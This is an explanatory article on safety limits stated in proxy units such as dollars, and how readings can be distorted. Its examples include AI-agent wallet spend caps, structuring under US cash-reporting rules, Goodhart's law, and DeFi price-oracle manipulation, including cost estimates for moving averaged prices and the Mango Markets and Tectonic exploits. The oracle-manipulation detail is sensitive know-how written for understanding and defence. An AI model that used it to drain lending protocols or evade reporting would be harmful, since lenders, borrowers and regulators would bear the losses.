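# Safety limits stated in units that an adversary can distort

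## Safety limits, proxy units and how a reading can be distorted

A safety limit is a rule that keeps an activity below the level at which it would do unacceptable harm. Many such rules use a proxy unit, a countable quantity that stands in for the harm. A lending rule uses dollars, a rule against money laundering uses amounts of cash, and some AI laws use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. These limits are easy to check, but someone may be able to change the count without changing the danger.

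Suppose the owner of an automated agent, a program that makes payments on its own, limits it to sending $100 a day. The agent holds several crypto assets, so the wallet software needs their prices to apply the limit. It gets these from a price feed, a service that reports what assets are worth. If the agent sends assets worth $1,000 but the feed wrongly values them at $50, the software lets the payment through because $50 is below the limit.

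Wallets of this kind are on the market. Cobo's *Spend limits*, from the manual for a wallet that AI agents operate, describes dollar limits on single payments and on total spending over rolling windows of one hour to 30 days. The software converts each payment to dollars at current market prices. If the price feed has no price for an asset, the software skips the per-payment dollar limit and the payment proceeds. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a similar dollar limit over a rolling 24 hours.

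### The parts of a limit

The price feed is the instrument in this example. Other limits use other instruments, such as a meter, an account log or an estimate of compute, and the number an instrument produces is the reading. A limit can be either a cap, which blocks whatever exceeds it, or a threshold, which triggers duties or scrutiny but forbids nothing. Cobo offers both. Its per-transaction cap denies a payment outright, while its review threshold holds the payment until the owner has looked at it. MetaMask's limit behaves like a threshold, since a payment above it prompts a request for the owner's approval.

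The owner wants the harm h to stay at or below H, the most harm anyone will accept, but the software can only keep the reading r at or below the limit L. Enforcing r ≤ L guarantees h ≤ H only if harm above H always produces a reading above L. That guarantee fails if r can change independently of h.

A third quantity, p, is between them and is the true amount of the proxy. In the example, p is 1,000, r is 50 and L is 100. For the limit to work, the instrument has to report p correctly and p has to track h. But p tracks h loosely at best, because $1,000 sent to a supplier whose goods arrive is no loss, while $90 sent to a thief is a loss that the cap permits. MetaMask's documentation gives an example without an adversary, in which an owner who swaps $10 of one coin into ether, and later swaps the ether into another coin, has used $20 of the daily limit and still holds roughly $10.

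People accept this looseness because they often cannot measure harm in time to prevent it. MetaMask's software estimates a payment's value before signing it, when nobody knows whether the owner will lose anything. A bank teller can count a customer's cash but cannot see where it came from. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model the same problem formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their regulator has a goal G(s), which depends on the state of the world s, but does not know enough to act on it. The regulator therefore uses a proxy M(s) and permits only the states for which M(s) falls on the right side of some value c.

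### Four distortions

The agent's $1,000 payment passed because of an understated reading. Car makers produced understated readings with defeat devices, the main example in *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022). These devices cut a vehicle's emissions during tests and weakened its emissions controls the rest of the time. The laboratory's sensors may have worked correctly, but the car they measured behaved differently on the road.

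Some limits compute the allowance from a reading, so an adversary gains by raising that reading. Suppose the owner lets the agent spend a tenth of its holdings each day. If the holdings are worth $1,000, the allowance is $100. If the feed values the same holdings at $10,000, the allowance becomes $1,000, which is everything the agent has. Lending protocols, the blockchain programs that lend against deposited collateral, have this structure. Whether it is safer for a reading to be too high or too low depends on where it enters the formula.

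An adversary can get around a limit by splitting a transaction, even when every reading is accurate, because limits apply per payment, per day or per account. Ten payments of $100 pass a per-payment cap that would have stopped one payment of $1,000. This is a reason to add rolling windows, as Cobo does, but ten agents with $100 each would get past the daily window too. In US banking law, this is structuring. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade such reporting. Its example is a customer who deposits $9,900 at a time on several different days.

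An adversary can also trigger a limit on purpose. If the feed values a $5 payment at $500, the limit stops the agent from paying its bill, and somebody may profit from that. In a footnote, Perez-Richet and Skreta mention the German artist Simon Weckert, who created a fake traffic jam on Google Maps by walking a cart full of mobile phones along a Berlin street. Weckert did this as a performance and wasn't attacking a limit, but the same trick, used against a rule that closes a road or halts a market, would stop people who were doing nothing dangerous.

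### Manipulation and drift

FinCEN describes the prosecution of a man who brought stacks of cash to a bank. When the teller began to prepare the required report, he took $100 back from each stack and eventually deposited $9,900. The bank recorded that amount accurately. The man had reduced the proxy, the amount deposited, just enough to fall below the reporting threshold, without changing whatever was suspicious about the money.

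This failure differs from the price feed's. The feed gave a false reading of an unchanged quantity, so a better feed would have caught the payment. The depositor really did move the proxy, in order to escape the limit, so no improvement in counting would have caught him. US lawmakers responded by defining the offence by its purpose. According to FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators, the statute covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", if the purpose is to evade the reporting rule. The sums need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Prosecutors therefore had to show that the depositor knew of the requirement and divided the money to avoid it. This closes the gap in principle, but it requires a slow inquiry into intentions, which counting cash was supposed to make unnecessary.

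Drift is a change in the relation between proxy and harm that nobody caused in order to escape the limit. One example is the same $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent figure in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Inflation had made the rule about seven times stricter in real terms without anyone deciding that it should be. The number of reports rose by about 62 percent after fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of the filed reports in FinCEN's search portal. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut each year's filings by at least 90 percent. In September 2026, Treasury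 Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Drift and manipulation can look alike in the data, since both appear as a limit that no longer separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, but they need different remedies. Indexing the threshold to prices would have fixed the drift but not stopped structuring, because a depositor who knows the new figure can stay under it too.

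### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The decay of a proxy under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This prompted his remark, at a conference in Sydney, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation of one field. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprints the paper behind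 the remark, a study of Britain's troubled experience with the monetary system it adopted in 1971.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind were statistically real but depended heavily on the institutions in force while the data were accumulating. They could fail without anyone cheating. The social psychologist Donald Campbell included cheating in his version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote. He argued that the more weight social decisions put on a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it monitors.

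Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a proxy comes apart from a goal into four:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals breaks it.

The adversarial variant matters most for safety limits. In one of its subcases, the adversary learns which metric the regulator uses and chooses its cases accordingly. The paper's simple model writes the metric as the goal plus an error term, M = G + X. The adversary looks for cases with a large X, which the regulator's own filter lets through, so it doesn't have to falsify anything. When the limit is a ceiling, the sign flips, and the adversary looks for cases where the reading understates the danger.

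Another subcase is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator rewards a metric, and the other party changes the metric through some other cause unrelated to the goal. The man with the stacks of cash comes close to this pattern, because the reporting rule gave him a reason to want a smaller count, and he could get one by taking $100 off each stack.

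El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, especially its tail, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Depending on that tail, pushing the measure further may stop helping the goal or may damage it, and long tails make trouble more likely. The popular slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is therefore too sweeping. An instrument that is accurate almost every day can still have a long tail if someone can force a large error on the day it suits them.

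### Weighing the cost of distortion against the gain

None of this predicts which limits will fail. The economics of misreporting is more useful for that, because it treats distortion as a choice that has a cost. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, consider two parties who share risk. One has an uncertain income that is public but that they can falsify at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify has terms that stay constant over a low range of income. Above that range, they vary by less than one dollar for each dollar of income. Nobody gains by falsifying income within the low range because the terms there don't depend on it. The best contract overall may still allow some falsification.

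A safety limit has no such gentle slope. A reading of 99 passes and a reading of 101 does not, so a small movement near the line can capture the entire gain. Perez-Richet and Skreta analyse pass-or-fail tests of this kind. In their model approval is worth 1 to the party under test, and passing off a true state s as a better state t costs γc(t|s), an amount that grows with the distance between s and t and with the scale factor γ. The true standard is 0, and states below it are non-compliant. When falsification is expensive, the designer does best to set the pass mark above the true standard, at the point ŝ where

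γc(ŝ|0) = 1.

For a party exactly on the borderline, faking a pass then costs 1, which is what the pass is worth. A party below the borderline would have to exaggerate more, at a cost above 1, so it does not try. For parties between 0 and ŝ, who do comply, exaggerating enough to pass costs less than 1. All compliant parties therefore pass, and no others do.

This favorable result disappears as the cost of falsification falls. At intermediate costs, the designer has to approve some non-compliant parties part of the time to remove their incentive to falsify. At low costs, the designer also rejects some compliant parties. If falsification is free, the test gives useful information only if the designer can detect it.

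The general test is whether C, the cost of moving the reading across the limit, exceeds B, the gain from getting across. If it does, anyone after that gain will leave the limit alone. A thief who gets $1,000 past the agent's $100 cap gains at most an extra $900, so the cap holds if shifting the price feed that far costs $5,000. C depends on the instrument, but B grows as more systems rely on it. If a thousand such wallets rely on the same feed, the cost may still be $5,000, while the gain may be as much as $900,000.

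The rule-maker can change both B, the benefit of falsifying a reading, and C, the cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines and damage to reputation among the costs of falsification, so a statute against structuring raises C without changing the measuring instrument. A reporting threshold usually leaves a smaller B than a cap does, because escaping a report is worth less than escaping a ban. Raising the stakes increases the incentive to falsify. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who manipulate the inputs to a prediction formula. If the cost of manipulation rises with its square, each person shifts an input by β/c, where β is the weight the formula gives that input and c is a cost parameter, so doubling the weight doubles the manipulation. The statistician can correct for this manipulation in advance if she knows the costs.

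That proviso is demanding. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik let people differ in how skilled they are at gaming a measure and how willing they are to do it. High scores then go both to people who deserve them and to people who are good at gaming, and the scores become less informative as the stakes rise. A regulator is more likely to be in this position than in the statistician's, since it will probably have a rough estimate of C for a typical person but little idea of C for the most skilled one. B can be just as hard to estimate, because it includes gains unrelated to getting past the limit. Weckert, for example, wanted a performance, and a person who trips a trading halt may only want to stop a competitor from trading.

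## Dollar limits that depend on a market price

The largest lending protocols are blockchain programs that hold billions of dollars in crypto assets. Aave had about $25 billion in June 2025, according to *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2025). DeFi, short for decentralized finance, refers to financial services that run on such programs.

A lending protocol can't check a borrower's income or go to court over an unpaid loan, as a bank can. It has only the borrower's blockchain address and the collateral, so it lends less than the collateral is worth. If the debt later comes too close to the collateral's value, anyone may act as a liquidator by repaying part of the debt and taking some of the collateral at a discount.

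### The borrowing limit

The most that a borrower may owe is

borrowing limit = permitted ratio × quantity of collateral × reported price.

*Collateral, LTV & Health*, from the manual of Morpho, another lending protocol, gives an example. A borrower deposits two coins that track the price of bitcoin. The protocol's price oracle, a price feed on a blockchain, reports $100,000 per coin, so the protocol values the collateral at $200,000. Debt in this market can be up to 86 percent of the collateral's value, which makes the limit $172,000. The borrower owes $150,000 and is safe for now. If the reported price fell to about $87,200, the limit would fall to $150,000 and liquidators could liquidate the position.

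The ratio is fixed in advance and the protocol counts the coins itself, but the price comes from an outside oracle. If the oracle reported $200,000 per coin, the limit would rise to $344,000 with the same two coins on deposit. If the coins would still sell for only $100,000 each, a borrower who used the whole limit would owe $344,000 against collateral worth $200,000. The borrower would have no reason to repay, and the lenders would bear the loss.

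Bartoletti and Lipparini prove, in a formal model of lending protocols, that a user with enough capital to push up a coin's price for a while can borrow more than the rules should allow. They also prove that a user who distorts prices can make other people's loans look under-collateralized and profit by liquidating them. Overstating the collateral price therefore endangers lenders, while understating it endangers borrowers, so biasing an oracle's price in either direction can't protect both. If the debt is in a coin whose price varies, that price matters too, because understating it makes the debt look smaller.

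### Prices from automated pools

Most oracles in use collect prices from exchanges and other sources outside the blockchain, according to *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026). A smaller group takes prices from trading on the blockchain itself. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (2024) describes a simple lending program that applies the formula above to such a price, taken from an automated pool.

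An automated pool holds two assets and trades one for the other by formula, with no human dealer. If it holds x coins and y dollars, every trade must keep the product constant:

x · y = k.

The pool's price for one coin is y/x, the ratio of its reserves. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $1,000, so k is 1,000,000 and the price is $1. A buyer pays in $1,000. The pool now has $2,000 and must hold 500 coins to keep the product the same, so the buyer receives the other 500. Ignoring fees, the price is now 2,000/500, or $4.

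Normally the $4 price wouldn't last, because traders who can buy the coin for $1 elsewhere would sell it to the pool until the price came back down. *Uniswap v2 Core* (Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson, 2020), the technical paper for a widely used exchange made of such pools, explains that this arbitrage keeps a pool's price close to the market's. But a lending program that reads the price before these traders act will use $4. The paper therefore describes the exchange's first version as unsafe to use as an oracle, since anyone could buy the coin, trigger whatever depended on its price, and sell it again in one transaction.

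A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so the lender needs no collateral. This lets someone with little money briefly use a very large sum, and *SecPLF* (2024) finds that flash loans let people attempt to manipulate an oracle at essentially no risk to themselves.

*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs an early case. The lending platform bZx took its prices from two exchanges on the blockchain. Within one transaction, its price for ether fell by 60 percent, from 268.30 to 108.44 units of a dollar-linked coin, while other platforms still showed 268.30.

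### Averages over time

One remedy is to use an average of recent prices instead of the latest one. Uniswap's second version keeps a running total, a(t), of the price at every second up to time t. A lending program reads the total at two moments and computes

average price = (a(t₂) − a(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁).

This is a time-weighted average price. The pool records its price once per block (a batch of transactions that the network adds together), before the block's first trade. A distortion that begins and ends inside one transaction therefore never enters the total, which removes the easiest use of flash loans. To affect the average, someone has to leave the price distorted at the end of a block, and arbitrageurs can then trade against it.

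Uniswap's developer guide, *Oracles*, estimates that the cost of moving a simple average price rises roughly in proportion to the money in the pool and the length of the window. Shifting a one-hour average by 5 percent should cost about as much as holding the price 5 percent off in every block for an hour, while arbitrageurs profit each time. Short windows give much less protection. *ACon²* (2022) attributes a loss at the lender Inverse Finance to a short window.

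A longer window makes the average slower to reflect real price changes. If a coin falls from $1 to 50 cents and stays there, a 30-minute average is still 75 cents after 15 minutes. Borrowing limits based on that average are then 50% higher than they should be, even though nobody has manipulated the price. A borrower who notices can buy the coin at 50 cents, deposit it, and borrow against the outdated average. So a protocol that lengthens its window to keep manipulators out also gives borrowers more time to exploit a real fall in price.

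### What it costs to move an average

Müller and colleagues give an exact formula for distorting a single pool at a single moment. They assume that the coin's true price doesn't change and value the manipulator's trades at that price. Multiplying or dividing the pool's price by r then costs

y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2),

where y₀ is the number of dollars in the pool at the start. A pool with ten times the money is ten times as expensive to move by the same factor. The formula leaves out fees and applies only to pools that spread their money across all possible prices. Many newer pools let depositors concentrate their money near the current price, so the cost depends on where they have put it. The paper also discusses how to extend the measure to a distortion that has to last for several blocks, but leaves the exact costs to later work.

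The published estimates disagree about that extension. The rule in Uniswap's guide assumes that the manipulator pays the arbitrageurs again in every block. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) challenged the belief that cost grows in proportion to the length of the window. It found that, for arithmetic averages, one large distortion in a single block could move the average as far as a modest distortion in every block, at a lower cost. The cost fell by orders of magnitude if the manipulator colluded with someone who produced two blocks in a row, since that person could undo the distortion before any arbitrageur profited from it.

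At the time, two blocks in a row were hard to plan for. Ethereum, the blockchain where most of this lending takes place, still used proof of work, in which computers compete to produce each block and nobody knows who will win the next one. In September 2022 it switched to proof of stake, in which validators put up coins as a deposit and take turns in an order that the network draws by lot ahead of time. A month before the switch, *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022), by the blockchain auditing firm ChainSecurity, warned that validators would know their turns up to 12.8 minutes ahead. Losses to arbitrageurs made up almost the entire cost of moving an average price, and a validator with two turns in a row could avoid them, though it would still need a great deal of capital.

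The capital required depends on the pool. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) assessed the oracle in the third version of the exchange, which their employer, Uniswap Labs, developed. They calculated the capital needed to shift a 30-minute average by 20 percent, roughly the safety margin of a typical loan, in a large pool that trades ether against a dollar-linked coin. A validator with two consecutive blocks would have to put in about $710 billion. With three, the figure dropped to $978 million, which they called prohibitively expensive but not entirely unfeasible.

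The drop is so steep because this version uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the prices together and takes a root. Thirty minutes contain 150 blocks. To raise the mean by 20 percent by distorting one block, the price in that block has to reach 1.2¹⁵⁰ times its normal level, or about 750 billion times. If the distortion covers ten blocks, the price in each has to reach only 1.2¹⁵ times its normal level, or about 15 times.

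These sums are capital rather than losses, since the validator would get most of the money back, minus fees, when reversing the trade. A flash loan can't supply them because the money has to stay in the pool after the transaction ends, so large validators are the most likely attackers. By the estimate the three authors used, a validator with 1 percent of the network would get three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10 percent would get them 181 times a month. They thought large validators were unlikely to try the attack because it would destroy users' trust in them. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on validators protecting their reputation, whereas the old protection came from the arithmetic of trading.

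The estimates also come from one pool on one day, 4 September 2022. Depositing about $1.2 million more across a very wide range of prices would have raised the two-block figure by around $360 billion. A lender that relies on the average therefore depends on money that other people have left at extreme prices and can withdraw at any time.

Manipulating the price of a thinly traded coin takes much less capital. In April 2023, Chaos Labs, a firm that advises lending protocols on risk, studied a coin named LOOKS. It estimated that manipulating a 30-minute average would take $1.4 million if the manipulator controlled every block in the window, and $5.9 million, enough to empty the pool of the coin, if the manipulator controlled only a few. Chaos Labs and Uniswap Labs made different assumptions, but the differences are too small to explain why one estimate is in the millions and the other in the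 hundreds of billions. According to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, the lending protocol Euler moved several of its markets from time-weighted averages to price feeds from Chainlink, a company that supplies oracles.

### Medians over many sources

MakerDAO's *Oracle Module* describes a contract that takes the median of prices from an approved list of feeds and accepts a new value only when a minimum number of prices have come in. One corrupt feed reporting an absurd price has little effect, because extreme values barely move a median unless they make up half of the total.

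Müller and colleagues compare medians with means for an oracle that combines prices from several pools. They find that a median works best when each pool is weighted by the money in it. To distort the median by any amount, an attacker must then move pools that hold at least half of all the money. A mean with the same weights can cost up to about twice as much to distort slightly, because the cheapest way to shift it is to push every pool a little. Large distortions, however, can cost much less with the mean than with the median. Once a pool's price has passed three times its starting level, each further step costs less than the one before, so an attacker can shift the mean substantially by pushing a single pool to an extreme price. If arbitrageurs bring all the pools into line at once, the choice between mean and median makes no difference, and only the total amount of money in the pools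 matters.

Finding enough sources for a median is difficult for minor coins. They trade in few places, and *ACon²* observes that the operators of Chainlink's network have little incentive to provide prices for them. As a result, the coins that are easiest to manipulate often lack a multi-source oracle. Someone also has to choose and maintain the approved list. A median also doesn't show how far its sources disagree, which would be a useful warning.

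A protocol can also take the median of a price over time. To move that median, an attacker has to keep the price distorted for about half the window. Against an attacker who can do that, a median is weaker than a geometric mean. Chaos Labs calculated that raising LOOKS by 30 percent with control of 73 out of 144 blocks would take about $950,000 for a median and $4.2 million for a geometric mean. A median over time is also slow to reflect a real crash. A 30-minute median stays at the old price for 15 minutes and then drops all at once.

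### Bounds on price changes, and delays

An oracle can also limit how far its reported price moves. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister suggest that each new entry in the average could differ from the last by a factor of at most 2.5. Shifting the 30-minute average by 20 percent would then take 30 blocks instead of two. Real price changes that exceed the 2.5 limit would also take longer to come through. Sky (formerly MakerDAO) has a simpler version for some purposes, a wrapper around an existing price feed that never reports more than a fixed maximum. ChainSecurity examined it in *Code Assessment of the Capped Oracle Feed Smart Contracts* (2026). A fixed maximum only makes sense for an asset with a known ceiling, such as a coin that is supposed to be worth a dollar.

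A bound can also cause the harm it should prevent. Aave limits how fast the reported price of wstETH can grow. This coin represents staked ether and gains value against ether slowly and steadily, so a sudden rise would be suspicious. On 10 March 2026 an automated agent made its first update to the bound's settings. The contract let the reference rate rise by at most 3 percent every three days, so the agent couldn't raise it far enough, but it still set the date that matched the full increase. This put the ceiling below the true price. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) found that Aave understated the price by about 2.85 percent, which set off roughly $26.6 million of liquidations. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) counted 34 affected accounts and reported that Aave's risk contractor had promised compensation.

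The error did not come from an attack. LlamaRisk, which Aave's governing body partly funds, argues that a simulation before the update would have caught the mistake, and it uses the case to ask for the power to co-sign such updates. The size of the error shows a more general problem. Many borrowers keep so close to their limits that a bound has to be accurate to within a few percent, but the tighter the bound is, the more often unmanipulated prices will hit it.

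A delay postpones the use of a price without changing it. Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)* describes a contract that holds each new price in a queue, normally for an hour, before the lending system uses it. If the price is plainly wrong, Sky's officials can freeze the feed or, in the worst case, trigger a shutdown of the whole system.

The delay can be shorter than an hour, because the contract permits one update in each clock hour, whenever the previous one took place. If someone makes an update at 1:50 that queues a false price, the next update can come at 2:00, and the false price takes effect after ten minutes. Sky chose this deliberately, so that people would know to check the queue at the top of every hour. The scheme works only if somebody does check and recognises a bad price on sight. The delay also means that in a real crash, the system lends for up to an hour against a price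 that everyone knows is too high. MakerDAO notes that more frequent updates make an oracle more sensitive but also more expensive to run.

### Accurate oracles in manipulated markets

All of these designs try to make the reported price match the market price, so they don't help if someone has manipulated the market price itself. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* gives the example of an asset that would trade at $100 without manipulation. If an oracle reports $70 while the market price is still $100, the oracle is at fault. If someone has driven the market price to $200 and the oracle reports $200, the oracle is working correctly, but the lending protocol still doubles the borrowing limit.

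The distinction is sound, though it also suits Chainlink, which sells price feeds, because it puts the second kind of loss outside the vendor's responsibility. In the second case the reading is accurate, as it was for the $9,900 bank deposit, so a better instrument wouldn't help. Chainlink says its feeds give more weight to the exchanges with the most trading and filter out outliers, so manipulating a few small exchanges shouldn't affect them. Even if that is entirely right, it covers only distortions of part of the market. If a coin trades almost entirely on one or two small exchanges, there is no larger market to correct its price.

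Even an accurate market price applies only to the next small trade, but a lender needs to know how much money the whole deposit would bring in if liquidators had to sell it. Before anyone trades in the pool with 1,000 coins and $1,000, an oracle correctly reports a price of $1. A deposit of 1,000 coins therefore counts as $1,000, but selling all of them into that pool would bring in only $500. For a coin with little trading, multiplying quantity by price overstates the collateral's value even on an ordinary day. Chainlink itself tells developers to study the market for each asset before they decide how much to lend against it.

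### Limits in coins and ceilings on debt

A protocol can therefore add limits that don't depend on the reported price. The most common is a supply cap, which limits how many coins of one kind all users together may deposit. Inflating a coin's reported price doesn't loosen a cap of 10,000 coins. Aave's *Supply Borrow Caps* lists price oracle manipulation among the attacks these caps are meant to mitigate.

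Gauntlet, another firm that advises protocols on risk, explained in early 2023 how it chose such caps for Aave. For most coins, it estimates how many a manipulator would have to deposit before pushing up the price could be profitable. It compares that number with measures of how easily the market could absorb a sale, and the lowest figure becomes the cap. The cautious version uses two such measures: the number of coins it would take to move prices on blockchain exchanges by 25 percent, and 30 percent of the coins in circulation on that blockchain. The looser version uses half of average daily trading volume as one of its tests. Traders can inflate volume by buying from themselves, but because the cap is the lowest figure, inflated volume alone can't raise it above the other tests. Gauntlet keeps the exact break-even figures secret, so outsiders can't check them.

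Caps set in coins need constant adjustment. According to LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), deposits of one bitcoin-backed coin on Aave had reached 99.7 percent of their 20-coin cap in July 2026, leaving almost no room for more. LlamaRisk recommended doubling the cap. A cap that is too high attracts less attention because depositors have no reason to complain about it. If trading in a coin falls sharply, a cap that was prudent in January may be far too high by June.

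A supply cap also does not by itself limit how many dollars can be borrowed. Suppose the cap is 10,000 coins, the price is $1 and loans can be up to 80 percent of the collateral's value. Borrowers can take at most $8,000 against the coin. If the reported price rises to $10, they can borrow $80,000 against the same 10,000 coins. A debt ceiling limits the total that borrowers may owe against one kind of collateral, so a ceiling of $20,000 stops lending at that amount whatever the coin's reported price.

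A debt ceiling is also a limit in dollars, but it limits the amount borrowed rather than the value of the collateral. Aave applied its debt ceilings to collateral against which users could borrow only approved stablecoins, which are coins designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The count therefore depended on how many stablecoins the protocol had lent, which was known exactly, and not on the price of the risky collateral. Gauntlet considered the ceilings most suitable for assets with a short track record or unknown risks. But once a ceiling is full, ordinary borrowers can't get a loan, however good their collateral.

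Aave removed debt ceilings in version 3.7 of its software, although some installations may still run version 3.6, which has them. It replaced them with isolated categories, in which a borrower can use only the collateral assigned to that category. Aave says these also let it accept new or volatile assets without exposing the rest of the protocol. As Aave describes the new rule, however, it restricts which assets count as collateral without capping the total dollars that users may borrow against them. The borrowing limit within a category is again a ratio times the quantity of collateral times its reported price.

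## What price manipulation did to lending limits, 2020 to 2026

People have exploited distorted prices in lending protocols since at least 2020. In that year's bZx case, the distortion lasted a single transaction. Two of the largest cases since then took 20 to 30 minutes. In both, someone drove up the price of a thinly traded coin and borrowed against it before the price fell.

### Mango Markets, 2022

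Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where users could trade crypto assets, deposit them as collateral, and withdraw other assets up to a limit that depended mainly on the value of their accounts. Users did not have to give their names or addresses, and holders of the exchange's own coin, MNGO, governed it by vote. On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $114 million, almost everything Mango had to lend.

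The most detailed account is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States. The complaint gives one side's allegations, but Eisenberg has never denied making the trades, only that they were illegal.

His collateral was more than 400 million contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO. At the usual price of about $0.04, the position was worth about $19 million. In less than 30 minutes, he bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to raise Mango's reference price to $0.54. Mango now valued the contracts at over $200 million, and he borrowed against that figure. Once he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about $0.02, and the collateral no longer covered the debt.

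Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three exchanges. At about 6:45 that evening, the coin cost $0.13 on the first, $0.45 on the second and $0.91 on the third, a mean of about $0.50. Using the median instead would have given $0.45, still 11 times the usual price, because Eisenberg had raised the price on all three.

He could do this because so little MNGO was traded. On the second exchange, he raised the price more than tenfold by buying a little over $75,000 of it. An average hour's trading there was about 120,000 coins, worth less than $5,000. Even if he had spent a hundred times as much on each of the other two exchanges, he would have spent about $15 million on MNGO, plus the $10 million he had deposited with Mango, to borrow $114 million.

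Eisenberg could not be sure of these costs in advance. Six days earlier, he wrote of a possible "9 figure payday" in a private chat, screenshots of which a journalist later published. He also wrote that he did not know how much "hidden liquidity" there was, meaning how many sellers would appear once the price began to rise. The possibility that a market is deeper than it looks deters some manipulators.

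A limit in contracts would have worked better than one in dollars. In early October the second exchange traded at most 3.2 million MNGO a day, so Eisenberg's position was about 125 times the volume of its busiest day. If Mango had capped the combined position of all users at ten times that volume, or 32 million contracts, the contracts would have been worth about $17 million at the inflated price. A limit per user would have been useless because anyone could open more accounts without giving a name, and Eisenberg had two accounts, according to the CFTC.

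The next day he offered to return about $51 million if Mango agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation and let him keep the rest as a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a security flaw. Mango's published rules capped bounties at $1 million and excluded flaws that the finder had already exploited. Even so, on 13 October the holders of MNGO approved a revised deal, under which he returned about $67 million and kept $47 million. Mango added $25 million from its own treasury to compensate users.

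On 15 October Eisenberg wrote on Twitter that he had been "using the protocol as designed", even if its developers had not foreseen all the consequences of their settings. The vote of MNGO's holders did not bind the government, and by the time the CFTC sued him on 9 January 2023, he was in federal custody. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued him, treating MNGO as a security and putting the sum at $116 million (SEC, 2023).

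### Coins with hardly any market

The largest case of this kind in 2026 closely resembles Mango. On 30 August somebody raised the price of TONIC, the coin of the lending protocol Tectonic, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes and borrowed an estimated $75 million against it. TRM Labs, which sells crypto-tracing software, reports in *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) that only about $305,000 of TONIC had traded in the preceding week. The loans were 245 times that amount. Another analysis of the blockchain's records puts the loss at $119.5 million.

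Tectonic had let users borrow only 20 percent of their TONIC's value. This looks cautious, but a low ratio protects lenders only against errors of a certain size. A borrower who uses the whole limit owes more than the collateral is worth if

permitted ratio × (reported price / real price) > 1.

With a loan-to-value ratio of 20 percent, lenders are protected until the reported price reaches five times the true price. In the Morpho market described earlier, where the ratio is 86 percent, they lose that protection once the price is overstated by about 16 percent. Protecting them against a hundredfold rise in the reported price would require a ratio of 1 percent, and nobody would deposit collateral on those terms.

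Tectonic set the 20 percent ratio in February 2022 and still applied it four and a half years later. By then users hardly used the coin as collateral, posting only $25,997 of it in all of August. A cap on the number of coins deposited, set at ten times that amount at the ordinary price, would have inconvenienced hardly anyone and limited loans to about $5.2 million after the same hundredfold price rise. Caps in coins can also be evaded, and somebody got past one at the lending protocol Venus in March 2026.

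Most of the money was recovered, but the lending limit played no part in this. Tectonic runs on the Cronos blockchain, which has at most 100 validators, few enough to agree quickly. They halted the chain within minutes and restarted it the next day from a point before the attack. This cancelled the loans still on Cronos, worth about $68.7 million. About $6 million had already moved to Ethereum, where Cronos's validators could not reverse transactions. A rollback also cancels everyone else's transactions from the same period. A blockchain with many independent validators could hardly arrange one so fast.

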